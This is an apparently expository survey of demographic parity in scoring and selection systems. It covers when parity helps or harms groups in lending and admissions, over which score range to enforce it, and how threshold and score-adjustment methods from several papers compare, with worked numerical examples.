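A borrower's expected gain from a loan is positive only if the probability of repayment, p, is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only when p is above 4/5. It therefore refuses loans to people with p between 2/3 and 4/5, who would gain from them on average.

If the bank lends to more and more of the disadvantaged group, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average score rises at first. The gain is largest when the last borrower has a repayment probability of 2/3. After that, each further loan reduces the gain, and eventually the group's average score is lower than if the bank had lent it nothing. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between lending and average score the *outcome curve*.

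Parity changes the group's selection rate, and so the bank's position on the curve. It helps the group if the new rate gives a larger average gain in score than the rate that maximises profit. It does relative harm if the gain is smaller, and active harm if the average score falls.

One condition that matters is the size of the group. In the loan example with 60 and 40 good borrowers, consider raising both selection rates by one percentage point, somewhere between 40% and 60%. The extra borrowers in group A repay, and those in group B default. If g is group B's share of all applicants, this pays when

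(1 − g) × 1 > g × 6

or when g is below 1/7. With two equal groups, the lender prefers to cut group A's rate to 40%. But if group B makes up less than a seventh of applicants, the lender prefers to lend to 60% of both groups, so a third of its loans to group B end in default. Using Liu and colleagues' point values, group B's average gain falls from 30 points under perfect prediction to zero. They prove a general version of this: if the disadvantaged group is small enough, parity can push its selection rate almost up to the rate the bank would choose for the other group, and if that rate is too high for the disadvantaged group, its scores fall.

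Whether parity lowers a group's average credit score also depends on how strict the bank is. Liu and colleagues simulated lending to Black and White borrowers with the same credit data as Hardt and colleagues, setting the Black share of the population at 18%. Parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit. The stricter bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it turns away many more people who would benefit from a loan.

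Equal opportunity did not lower scores in either simulation, but Liu and colleagues found other settings in which it does harm and parity helps. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

Parity can also help more if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because the bank then starts out lending the group too little. This partly supports the argument from biased records, but parity can still lead the bank to lend the group too much.

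The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does no harm. It also assumes that the bank is more cautious than its borrowers' interests require. A predatory lender that profits from loans its customers can't afford would break that assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that wants to help the disadvantaged group could maximise that group's expected gain, within a limit on lost profit. The bank would need a reliable estimate of how loans affect people.

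### When selection improves a group's prospects

Paaßen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by following groups over many rounds. In their example, 300 people compete for 50 places each round, and 100 of them belong to a protected group. A perfectly accurate system gives the places to the people with the highest scores. Each group's average score then changes according to how many of its members got a place:

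new average = 0.5 × old average + 5 × selection rate

If the protected group starts out even slightly behind, it gets fewer places, which lowers its average score, so it gets even fewer places in the next round and eventually none. The other group's selection rate settles at 25% and its average score at 2.5, while the protected group's average falls to zero. The system satisfies equalized odds throughout because it never makes a mistake. Under parity, both groups have a selection rate of one in six and their averages converge to about 1.67. A single threshold is then enough to produce equal selection rates.

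In this model, the population's average score is about 1.67 with or without parity. Parity only spreads the scores more evenly. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't necessarily realistic and say they meant to show that such a cycle is possible. In an earlier model of the labour market, from 2018, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen found that temporarily imposing parity on entry-level jobs could lead to lasting equality.

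These models differ from Liu and colleagues' mainly in whether selection benefits people who would otherwise miss out. Paaßen and colleagues assume that every selection improves the group's prospects, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model some borrowers default and end up worse off. A training place is probably closer to the first case, and a large loan to the second. Whether parity helps in a particular case is therefore partly an empirical question.

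### What selection is worth

Wilms and Heitz similarly object that comparing selection rates treats selection as equally good for everyone selected. A medical treatment with severe side effects, for example, may help patients who have the disease and harm those who don't.

In the loan example, the average credit score rises by 45 points in group A and 30 in group B with perfect prediction. Lending to 50 people in each group reduces those gains to 37.5 and 15 points. The selection rates are now equal, but the gap in benefit has grown from 15 points to 22.5. Someone who cared about the benefits would prefer the unequal selection rates. So would someone who wanted the worse-off group to do as well as possible. Wilms and Heitz consider that aim as one of several alternatives to equality, such as making sure that every group reaches some minimum.

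The case for parity is strongest where selection is worth about the same to everyone and the prediction has little to do with who deserves to be selected. Information about an opportunity is a good example. A city might show an advertisement for apprenticeships only to people likely to click on it. But low interest is a poor reason to keep someone from hearing about an apprenticeship, especially if their interest is low because nobody told people like them about apprenticeships before. Liu and colleagues mention that computer companies in the 1980s aimed their advertising at men, which arguably contributed to the gender gap in computing.

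### Parity among comparable people

*Conditional parity* is a compromise. It requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect L:

P(S > t | L = l, G = a) = P(S > t | L = l, G = b) for every value l

*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) uses university admissions to show that comparing men and women overall can lead to radically different conclusions from comparing them within each department. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women to the second, with the rest applying to the other department, the university admits 52% of men and 28% of women. Conditional parity holds exactly, but the overall impact ratio is 0.54.

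Whether this is fair depends on whether the choice of department is a legitimate reason for the difference. If applicants choose freely and the second department is small, the reason may be legitimate. If schools steer girls away from the first department's subject, or the university gives fewer places to subjects that women prefer, conditioning on department hides the problem.

Conditional parity can become almost any criterion, depending on the choice of L. It is ordinary parity if L is empty and equalized odds if L is the true outcome. If L contains every feature the model uses, as in the formula in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), any model that ignores group membership passes, because people with identical features get identical scores. A bank could pass by conditioning on postcode, even if postcode is mostly a proxy for race. It is therefore better to choose the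 factors before seeing the results, explain why each one is relevant to the decision, and also report the unconditional gap.

### A gap as evidence and a gap as a wrong

People who object to a gap may mean different things. Some assume that groups would have similar selection rates unless something made them differ, so they treat the gap as evidence and ask the decision maker to explain it. A good enough explanation should satisfy them. Hardt and colleagues take this view even of their own criterion. They say that a violation calls for further scrutiny but doesn't prove unfairness, and that meeting the criterion doesn't prove fairness.

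Others think the gap is wrong in itself. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) connects parity with "collectivist egalitarianism", the view that groups as such have a claim to equal shares. The standard objections are that parity isn't meritocratic and reduces efficiency. Someone who holds the collectivist view would object to the gap even if every record were accurate and every applicant had had the same chance to prepare. Paaßen and colleagues make a third kind of argument, objecting to what the gap will cause, whatever its origin.

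If the gap is evidence, statistics alone usually can't explain it. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary scores. The first combines a person's financial activity with something that merely reveals their group, such as the languages they speak at home. The second uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Most people would call the first score profiling and find the second easier to defend. But Hardt and colleagues construct the cases so that score, group and repayment are related in the same way in both. Any test that uses only those three things, including parity, equalized odds and calibration, therefore gives both scores the same result. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out what the features mean and why they predict repayment.

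## Should parity hold for all scores or only where action follows?

People who agree that a system should satisfy demographic parity can still disagree about which scores parity should cover. A hospital could equalise the distribution of risk scores across demographic groups over the whole scale, or only in the range where a score can lead to treatment. The better choice depends on how people use the scores, and partly on who chooses the range.

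### Why the action region might be enough

Scores affect people through decisions. In the earlier fraud example, both groups have the same scores above the cut-off of 70, but the other 90% of claims score between 40 and 70 in group A and between 10 and 40 in group B. An insurer could make the whole distributions equal by lowering these scores by 15 points in group A and raising them by 15 points in group B. It would still investigate the same claims, and if the scores were accurate before, 90% of the scores would now be wrong.

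Le Nhat and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses predicted risk to choose patients for intensive monitoring. Patients above the critical risk should get comparable treatment whatever their group, but a difference between groups among low-risk patients changes nobody's care. They make the same point about subsidised housing, where only the applicants at the top of the ranking can get a home.

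De Vos and colleagues also argue from EU law, which doesn't say that parity must hold across all of a model's possible outputs. If someone's score is too low to lead to action whichever way the developer corrects the model, the legal effect on that person is the same. They conclude that parity in the action region could satisfy the law equally well. This is plausible, but it doesn't hold everywhere, because an employer in New York City has to publish impact ratios at the median score, and a correction confined to high scores might not change those ratios.

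The action region can also be much wider than a single cut-off suggests because, as De Vos and colleagues point out, the best threshold may differ from person to person. Suppose a phone company can spend €20 on an incentive that always persuades a customer to stay. The offer pays if the customer's probability of leaving, multiplied by what the customer is worth, exceeds €20. The cut-off is 0.5 for a customer worth €40 and 0.1 for one worth €200, so the action region for these two customers starts at 0.1.

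A larger budget lowers the cut-off, so the region where parity is required should start at the lowest cut-off the organisation might use, which may be well below the current one.

### When thresholds and uses change

Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, applied several standard corrections to the Adult census data and then changed the share of people selected. The gap between groups varied widely as that share moved away from each method's default. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) acknowledges that its own method has the same limitation, so an organisation that changes its acceptance rate has to redo the correction.

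Even a tiny change in the cut-off can bring back much of the gap between groups. Le Nhat and colleagues illustrate their correction with simulated scores, and the formula that generates those scores implies that about 88% of one group and 30% of the other score above zero. The correction puts exactly half of each group above zero. It raises a fifth of the lower-scoring group above zero, which leaves none of that group's scores just below it, and sets the scores of 38% of the higher-scoring group to exactly zero. If the organisation then lowers its cut-off from 0 to −0.1, it selects all of that 38% and nobody new from the other group, so the selection rates go from equal to about 88% and 50%. This 38-point gap is still smaller than the original 58 points, but it would surprise anyone who relied on the correction to keep the rates equal.

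Organisations also find new uses for scores they already have. The insurer in the fraud example might decide to pay claims that score below 30 immediately, without the usual paperwork. This would speed up payment for 60% of group B and nobody in group A. The difference among low scores, which had no consequences before, would then affect how long people wait for their money.

*A Tale of Two Measures*, by Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues, argues for parity at every threshold partly because the people who use a model often didn't train it. They can't retrain it for a new threshold, and the developer can't know which thresholds they will choose. This argument is strong for a credit bureau that sells scores to hundreds of lenders, but much weaker for a hospital that built a model for one purpose, because it can recheck the scores before using them for something else.

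Waiting lists extend the action region below the initial cutoff. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) notes that people just below a threshold are treated very differently from people just above it, despite having similar scores. A waiting list reduces this difference. If a clinic has 200 places and a quarter of patients decline, it will make offers down to about the 267th patient. An auditor who looked only at the first 200 offers would miss a gap among the remaining 67.

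Some uses of scores have no decision threshold. If an insurer charges €10 for each point of risk, every point affects what someone pays, so it is right to weight every threshold equally, as W₁ does. A W₁ of 3 points means that customers at the same rank in the two groups pay premiums that differ by €30 on average.

Charpentier and colleagues cite EU and UK pay-reporting rules, which require medians and quartiles, as examples of fairness at a few chosen points. But pay is also an amount, and those points are spread across the whole distribution, so the rules are closer to a rough check of the full range than a check of one region.

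Most of these arguments support measuring the gap across the whole range of scores, but only some support removing it across that range. Measuring takes little work once the auditor has the scores and group labels, and it doesn't make any prediction worse. An organisation can reasonably measure the gap at all scores and correct it only at those that trigger decisions, provided it reconsiders this when the use of the scores changes.

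### Choosing the region that looks fair

Whoever chooses the region can choose one with a small gap. In the earlier exam example, an examiner who reported only cut-offs from 48 to 52 would find no gap above about 3.3 percentage points. Yet at the scholarship cut-off of 70, one group wins scholarships nearly eight times as often as the other.

Charpentier and colleagues warn that an organisation could use their method as a superficial layer of "fairness compliance" without dealing with deeper harms. They recommend publishing the chosen scores, testing alternatives, and consulting stakeholders and experts. They also recommend checking error rates, extreme scores and subgroups, documenting how the organisation collects and protects data on group membership, and continuing to monitor the system once it is in use.

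Testing alternatives helps only if somebody other than the organisation can choose them. A simpler safeguard is to publish each group's selection rate at about 20 cut-offs across the scale. Readers can then check whichever region of the scale they choose, so the organisation gains little by picking a convenient one.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe a similar abuse, in which someone tries many groups or metrics and reports only the results that suit them. They trained a model on US medical-expenditure data to predict how much care people use. Of 12 metrics, 4 suggested a bias against White people and 8 a bias against Black people. They didn't study the choice of score region, but someone could also try many regions and report only the results that suit them.

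Their remedies include choosing and justifying the metric before seeing any results, registering the plan publicly, and widening confidence intervals to account for the number of comparisons. The first two also work well for regions. Wider intervals are less useful against an organisation that wants to look fair, because they guard against false alarms but also make it easier to report "no significant difference". In the medical data, the difference in true positive rates by race was 12.1 percentage points, with an interval of 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for 134 comparisons, the interval included zero.

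### A band around the threshold

Between a single cut-off and the whole scale, an organisation can choose a band of plausible cut-offs. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* gives the example of a bank whose appetite for risk varies. The bank doesn't know its future cut-off, but it knows that it will lend only where defaults are rare, so it wants to treat groups alike at every cut-off in that range. (The paper applies this to error rates, but the reasoning works for selection rates too.)

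He and colleagues use intervals of within-group ranks, which can serve the same purpose. Suppose the applicants ranked between 15% and 25% from the top of their own group have the same distribution of scores in every group. Then any common cut-off that admits between 15% and 25% of one group admits the same share of the others. This holds however the groups' scores differ outside that band.

This is a better justification for a band than the one He and colleagues give. They argue that schools automatically accept very high scorers and reject very low scorers, so unfairness there is less likely to cause controversy. But a lack of controversy may only mean that applicants can't see the scores. Automatic decisions also get less scrutiny, so a mistaken low score may never be noticed. And biased labels can do the most damage among the highest scores, as in the earlier lending example.

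The extreme scores may also all belong to one group. In the example with employers' references, the scores were 0.8 or 0.2 in group A and 0.6 or 0.4 in group B. Suppose the employer hires everyone above 0.7, rejects everyone below 0.3 and reviews the rest. Half of group A is hired before anyone in group B is reviewed. A comparison within the contested range would not reveal this difference, because nobody from group A is in that range.

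He and colleagues advise choosing the most unfair interval that covers the historical selection rate. This is a good defence against convenient choices, but the historical rate can be out of date. A clinic that plans to raise its capacity from 10% to 20% of patients needs an interval that includes 20%.

A more serious problem is that the search for the worst interval tends to select narrow ones. For example, two groups might have normally distributed scores with means of 50 and 49 and a standard deviation of 10. The shares of the two groups above any cut-off differ by at most 4 percentage points. But people between the 48.5th and 51.5th percentiles of the first group score about 49.6 to 50.4, while those in the same percentile range of the second score about 48.6 to 49.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the partial measure takes its maximum value of 1. Almost any difference between groups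 will produce this maximum if the interval is narrow enough.

He and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by using wide intervals: 5% to 30% for census incomes, 0% to 25% for bank marketing and 70% to 100% for law students. An auditor who follows their advice should choose a width before searching and compare only intervals of that width. The auditor should also check the worst interval on new data, because the largest of many estimates is usually too large. After any correction, the auditor should repeat the search, because the correction may have moved the problem to another interval.

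### Matching the range to the use

| Use of the score | Where to check parity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | At the cut-off and a few scores on either side | Only passing matters, and the nearby scores show whether the result is stable |
| Movable cut-off | At every cut-off from the lowest to the highest the organisation might use | Parity at one cut-off doesn't guarantee it at another |
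| Fixed number of places | At the cut-offs for the smallest and largest likely number of offers, and between them | The cut-off depends on the places, the pool and how many people decline |
| Proportional treatment, such as pricing | Over the whole range | Every point changes what someone pays or receives |
| Human review | Over all the scores reviewers see, together with their decisions | Reviewers may react to any difference, and may treat groups differently at the same score |

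If treatment above a cut-off also depends on the score, as when a hospital monitors its highest-risk patients more closely, the parity check should continue to the top of the scale. A developer who sells scores without knowing how buyers will use them should check the whole range.

With a fixed number of places, it is easier to define the range by percentiles of the whole pool. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses percentiles to calculate the cut-off that exactly fills capacity. If there is room for 10% of people, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of everyone's scores. This percentile changes only when capacity does, even though the score at that percentile changes with every new pool. When places are very scarce, the impact ratio is unstable, so the auditor should combine several rounds. Tests of *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for correcting models, also show this instability.

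One system may need several of these checks. For the US score used to select patients for extra medical care, an auditor would compare the groups' selection rates at the 97th percentile, the automatic cut-off. Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, where doctors decided, the auditor would compare the groups' scores and how often doctors enrolled patients from each group who had the same score.

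## Changing the scores or thresholds to reduce a gap

An organisation that wants to close a gap can give each group its own threshold, adjust the scores its model has already produced, or retrain the model. The following example uses two invented groups of five people to show how the results differ. Before any change, the organisation selects everyone who scores above 50, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

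| Correction | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 45, 55, 65, 80 | 20, 35, 45, 55, 70 | 0 |
| Separate thresholds (60 for A, 50 for B) | 30, 45, 55, 65, 80 | 20, 35, 45, 55, 70 | 0 |
| Parity at 50 only | 30, 45, 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35, 45, 55, 70 | 2.5 |
| Parity at 50 and above | 30, 45, 50, 60, 75 | 20, 35, 45, 60, 75 | 12.5 |
| Parity at every score | 25, 40, 50, 60, 75 | 25, 40, 50, 60, 75 | 25 |

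All the corrections in the table bring both selection rates to 40% and select the same four people. Of the two people who scored 55, the one in group A loses their place and the one in group B keeps theirs.

If the organisation raises the cut-off to 60, the corrected scores with parity only at 50 give the two groups selection rates of 40% and 20%. If it lowers the cut-off to 42, the scores with parity from 50 upwards give rates of 80% and 60%. Only the fully equalised scores keep the rates equal at both cut-offs, but they also differ most from the original scores.

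### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest correction is to give each group its own threshold. The organisation picks a selection rate, such as 40%, and sets each threshold so that 40% of that group's recent scores lie above it. This requires recent scores and group labels but no true outcomes. Nobody's score changes, but the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision. US law forbids separate thresholds on employment-related tests.

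The rates match exactly on the scores used to set the thresholds, but only approximately on new people. For example, if an organisation uses the scores of 500 people in a group to set a threshold that should select 5% of that group, the true rate will typically be off by about 1 percentage point.

With five people per group, thresholds alone can only produce selection rates that are multiples of 20%. To select half of each group on average, the organisation could select the top two people in each group and give the third a 50% chance by lottery. A lottery also helps when many people share a score.

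Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use such lotteries to satisfy several criteria at once. They start with a trained model and a sample of people whose outcomes and groups are known. For each group, they work out the true and false positive rates at every threshold, and the combinations of rates that lotteries between thresholds can reach. They then search for the combination with the smallest loss that keeps the gaps between groups within chosen tolerances, and build a lottery that produces those rates while changing as few of the model's original decisions as possible.

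On data about reoffending (COMPAS) and income (ACSIncome), this method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. It changed few decisions and came close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The criteria conflict when base rates differ, but tolerating small gaps can make them compatible. For example, if two groups' base rates differ by 5 percentage points and both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, equalized odds holds and their selection rates differ by 3 points.

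### Parity at listed thresholds

Charpentier and colleagues adjust a model's scores so that the groups' CDFs agree at a few chosen scores. Their method needs the trained model, the list of chosen scores, and a sample of people whose groups are known, but it doesn't need their outcomes. In the strictest version, the user also chooses the share of each group at or below each score on the list.

The method works by attaching a price to scoring at or below a listed score. Suppose there is one listed score z. Someone in group a with original score s receives the new score y that minimises

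w_a × (y − s)² + λ_a × (1 if y ≤ z, otherwise 0)

Here w_a is the group's share of the population and λ_a is its multiplier. A positive multiplier pushes people over the threshold, and a negative one rewards staying at or below it. If several scores are listed, each group has a separate multiplier for each score.

In the ten-person example, z is 50 and the target is to have 60% of each group at or below it. Group B already meets this target, so its multiplier is zero. Group A has one person too many above 50, so its multiplier must be negative, which rewards scores at or below 50. Moving the person on 55 down to 50 adds ½ × 5² = 12.5 to the loss, and moving the person on 65 adds ½ × 15² = 112.5. Any reward between those amounts moves only the person on 55. People far from a listed score therefore keep their original scores.

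An algorithm finds the prices from the sample by minimising a convex function, which has no misleading local minima. The new scores must come from a grid of K evenly spaced values. Charpentier and colleagues prove that the expected error in the shares is at most a constant times

√(1/N) + K²/N

where N is the number of people in the sample. This holds however poor the original model is, though a poor model still gives poor predictions after the correction. The method also needs each person's group at decision time.

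The guarantee isn't much use at the sample sizes in the paper's own experiments. They used a grid of 201 values by default and, in one data set, reserved 20% of the 1,994 records for this step, so K²/N is about 100. An error in a share can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the constant is tiny. The paper's suggested grid size, the cube root of N, would leave only about seven possible scores.

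In their first experiment, Charpentier and colleagues generated 30 artificial datasets of 4,000 records each, with two equally likely groups whose outcomes differed in level and shape. They trained a decision tree, imposed parity at the three quartiles, and compared this with parity over a chosen range and over the whole grid. Parity at the quartiles reduced the gaps at those quartiles and changed predictions less than parity over the whole grid did.

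They also varied the source of the thresholds. Using quartiles of everyone's scores means changing both groups' scores, while using one group's quartiles means changing only the other group's scores to match at those thresholds. Those changes can be large if the groups start far apart.

The other experiment used a different kind of model (LightGBM) to predict the violent crime rate in 1,994 US communities, divided into two groups by their share of African-American residents. The results followed the same pattern.

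However, the main error measure in these experiments is the distance between the corrected and uncorrected predictions, so the uncorrected model has zero error by definition. The results therefore show that localised corrections change the predictions less, but not that they predict outcomes better.

### Parity above a threshold

Le Nhat and colleagues make the distribution of scores above a chosen score c the same in every group, and fix the share of each group at or below c at p. Like the previous method, theirs needs a trained model, a sample with group labels, and each person's group at decision time. The sample doesn't need to include outcomes.

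The first step is to find a person's rank u within their own group, counted from the bottom. The new score is then

min(c, Q_a(u)) if u ≤ p

max(c + ξ, average of all groups' scores at rank u) if u > p

Q_a(u) is the person's original score, and the average weights each group by its size. The tiny constant ξ (0.00001 in the experiments) ensures that everyone in the upper part scores above c.

In the example, c is 50 and p is 60%. The three lowest scores in each group stay the same unless they are above 50, so only group A's 55 changes, to 50. The fourth-lowest scores in the two groups, 65 and 55, both become 60, and the highest, 80 and 70, both become 75. The squared changes add up to 125, or an average of 12.5 per person.

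Le Nhat and colleagues prove that no other correction with this kind of parity has a smaller mean squared change, apart from a negligible amount due to ξ. The theorem assumes that scores are continuous, so that no sizeable share of a group has exactly the same score. It doesn't apply to the example, which only illustrates the rule, because each person makes up a fifth of their five-person group. With real data, Le Nhat and colleagues add random noise of up to a millionth of a point to separate tied scores.

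The relaxed version of the method searches for the p that requires the least change. In the example, that p is 60%, which means selecting 40% of each group. Selecting 60% of each group would require a mean squared change of 15, and selecting 20% would require 32.5.

For new people, the expected tail gap is guaranteed to be at most a constant divided by √(N × smallest group's share), whatever the model or the distribution of the data. The bound therefore depends on the number of people in the smallest group, which can be low even in a large data set. In the law school data described below, the correction step would use only about 400 non-white students, so the bound would be the constant times 1/√400, or 5 percentage points. If the action region contained 5% of each group, the correction there would use only about 20 of those students.

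Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method on three data sets:

| Data | Records | Predicted outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 22,342 students | Grade average | White and non-white |
| Communities & Crime | 1,994 communities | Violent crime rate | Higher and lower share of African-American residents |
| California Housing | 20,640 areas | Median house value | North and south |

The experiments held out 20% of each data set for testing, used 70% of the remainder to train a random forest of 200 decision trees, and used the other 30% for the correction. This was repeated 20 times, and the results were compared with those from the uncorrected forest and from full equalisation.

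The corrected CDFs matched closely above the threshold in all three data sets. As c rose, parity covered less of the scale, the mean squared error fell towards that of the uncorrected model, and the KS distance rose. The mean squared error compares predictions with true outcomes, unlike Charpentier and colleagues' main measure, so the experiments support the claim that enforcing parity over a smaller region reduces accuracy less.

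These results are less informative about very selective systems. Le Nhat and colleagues plotted the CDFs for the real data with p at 40%, which puts 60% of each group in the action region. Matching the top 5% is harder because fewer people determine each adjusted score.

### Training with partial parity

He and colleagues build parity into training instead of adjusting a finished model. Their method requires labelled training data that includes each person's group, an interval of within-group ranks, and a tolerance κ between 0 and 1.

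They first turn partial demographic parity into a condition on selection rates. For an interval from u to v, there must be a score θ_p for each rank p at which every group's selection rate lies between

p and p + κ × (v − u)

The condition stops just short of v to keep the upper limit within the interval. If the interval runs from 5% to 30% and κ is 0.1, the groups' selection rates may differ by at most 2.5 percentage points at these scores. The algorithm can't check infinitely many ranks, so He and colleagues used ten evenly spaced ones.

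Selection rates change in jumps, so a training algorithm can't use their slope to decide how to adjust the model. A method by He and colleagues replaces each jump with a short ramp, so that someone just above the threshold counts as slightly more than half selected. Each constraint then becomes one convex function minus another. At every step, the algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation and solves the easier problem. The approximation makes the constraint stricter, so an exact solution to the easier problem also meets the original constraint.

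He and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets close to a point where no small change improves the model without breaking a constraint, but a much better model could still exist. The constraints apply to the ramp and the training data, so the gap may be larger for new people.

This method does not require group membership at decision time, because the constraints use it only during training. But the linear model that He and colleagues tested does require it, because the model includes the person's group and multiplies it by every other feature, which in effect gives each group its own formula. An employer who wanted to avoid group-specific scoring would need to leave those terms out, and the experiments don't show how much that would reduce accuracy.

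They used three classification data sets:

| Data | People | Predicted outcome | Groups | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (a9a) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 5–30% |
| Bank | 41,188 | Client takes out a term deposit | Ages 25–60 and all others | 0–25% |
| Law school | 20,798 | Passes the bar exam first time | White and non-white | 70–100% |

The law school interval covers the bottom 30% because the model predicts that most students will pass, which puts its threshold near the bottom of the ranking.

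He and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives over five random splits of the data. One required an AUC of 0.5 between groups, and two others limited differences in how well the model ranked people with and without the outcome. The fourth added the gap in partial parity to the training objective as a penalty, with no fixed limit on the gap.

For partial demographic parity, their method was more accurate than the four methods it was compared with, at every level of fairness and on all three data sets. Plotted accuracies were roughly 81% to 86% for the census data and 87% to 91% for the other two, so the differences are at most a few percentage points. For the weak version, which applies at one threshold, their method was the most accurate at every level of fairness on the law school data. On the other two data sets, it was the most accurate only when fairness was at least 0.85,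 on a scale where 1 means no gap, and roughly tied otherwise.

The comparison with the penalty is the most informative, because the other three alternatives aim at different criteria and could be expected to do worse on this one. None of the four imposes full demographic parity, so the experiments don't measure how much accuracy an organisation keeps by requiring parity in only part of the range rather than all of it. Keeping that accuracy is the main practical reason for the narrower requirement.

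### Full equalisation

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) works out the most accurate way to give every group the same distribution of scores. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet studied the same problem that year. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) credits both papers and describes the correction as estimating each group's distribution of scores, finding a common distribution close to all of them, and then adjusting each group's scores to match it.

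With two groups, the common distribution comes from a short calculation. People at the same rank u must receive the same new score q. If w_a and w_b are the groups' shares of the population, the mean squared change at that rank is

w_a × (Q_a(u) − q)² + w_b × (Q_b(u) − q)²

This is smallest when q is the weighted average of the two original scores:

q = w_a × Q_a(u) + w_b × Q_b(u)

Substituting this value and averaging over all ranks gives the smallest possible change:

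mean squared change = w_a × w_b × W₂²

In the ten-person example, the groups are the same size and differ by 10 points at every rank, so the change is ½ × ½ × 100 = 25.

The correction needs a trained model, a sample with group labels, and each person's group at decision time, but no outcome data. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions are fair for any original model and any data distribution. If the original model predicts the average outcome correctly, the mean squared change in predictions equals the increase in mean squared prediction error.

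The weighted average moves the smaller group's scores further than the larger group's. If group A made up 90% of the population in the example, each of its scores would fall by 1 point and each of group B's would rise by 9. In Le Nhat and colleagues' law school data, about 92% of students are white, so full equalisation would move a non-white student's predicted grade by 92% of the gap at that rank and a white student's by 8%.

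### Removing only part of the gap

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues extended this approach to organisations that are willing to accept some difference between groups. The user chooses W₁, W₂ or W∞ and a maximum distance. For two groups and squared error, each choice leads to a simple rule for the difference between the groups' scores at each rank:

- **W₁:** subtract the same amount from every difference, and set differences smaller than that amount to zero.
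- **W₂:** multiply every difference by the same fraction.
- **W∞:** cap every difference at the maximum.

All three rules keep the weighted average at each rank unchanged. Suppose two groups differ by 2 points in the lowest third of ranks, 4 points in the middle third and 12 points in the top third. Halving each distance gives:

| Rule | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
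| Original difference | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Halve W₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Halve W₂ | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Halve W∞ | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Halving W₁ would be a poor choice here for a system that acts only on high scores, because most of the difference between groups at those scores would remain.

Removing half of a gap requires only a quarter of the mean squared change needed to remove all of it. In the ten-person example, lowering group A's scores by 2.5 points and raising group B's by 2.5 halves the distance, with a mean squared change of 6.25 instead of 25. But group A's 55 becomes 52.5 and group B's 45 becomes 47.5, so no decisions change at a cut-off of 50 and the selection rates are still 60% and 40%.

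Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. With two groups and 2,000 records per run, halving the original W₂ removed almost half the gap on new data and added about a quarter as much squared error as full parity did. In another simulation, with three groups whose average outcomes differed widely, the squared error was 1.14 with the loosest tolerance, 1.78 when half the original gap was allowed and 3.67 when no gap was allowed. The smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

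Full parity reduced accuracy much less in real data. Wang and colleagues used 2018 census records to predict the logarithm of income for 207,019 adults in California, comparing White adults with everyone else. The uncorrected model explained 58.2% of the variation. Correcting for full parity removed more than 90% of the gap on new data and lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points. Leaving about half the original gap in place recovered about 61% of the lost accuracy.

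The formula for the mean squared change helps explain the low cost. W₂ between the two groups was 0.19, and w_a × w_b can't exceed ¼, so full parity should add at most about 0.009 to the squared error. Incomes vary far more within each group than that. (The model did not use race to predict income, but the correction used it to adjust the predictions.)

With White, Black and Asian adults as separate groups, the largest gap was always between Black and Asian adults. Comparing each group only with White adults, who made up about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it. Setting the tolerance to zero reduced this gap by only 71% on new data, because Wang and colleagues had estimated the adjustment from a different sample. These income results come from a single split of the data, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

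Wang and colleagues' correction also needs each person's group at decision time.

### Scores bunched at the threshold

When a correction changes only part of the score scale, people's scores tend to cluster at the edge of that part. In Le Nhat and colleagues' simulation, 38% of one group ended up exactly at the threshold. Scores can also cluster just above the threshold when the organisation wants to select more people than the averaged scores would put above it.

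Suppose a hospital monitors patients with scores above 60 and wants to select 30% of each of two equal-sized groups. Scores are normally distributed in each group, with means of 50 and 40 and a standard deviation of 10. After the two groups' scores are averaged at each rank, only 6.7% of each group scores above 60. The correction therefore gives another 23.3% of each group a score of 60.00001. If the hospital later raised its cut-off to 60.1, the groups' selection rates would still be equal, but they would drop from 30% to under 7%. The hospital also couldn't use the new scores to decide which of the patients tied at 60.00001 to see first.

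### Lost calibration and changed rankings

If the original scores were calibrated, the adjusted ones usually won't be. After full equalisation in the ten-person example, the person in group A who originally scored 65 and the person in group B who originally scored 55 both score 60. If the original scores were calibrated percentages, that 60 would mean a 65% chance in group A and a 55% chance in group B. A lender that set interest rates from the adjusted repayment scores would overcharge borrowers in group A and undercharge those in group B.

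The organisation can avoid this by keeping both scores, using the adjusted one for selection and the original for estimating risk. If it uses separate thresholds instead, it needs only the original scores, because the thresholds don't change them.

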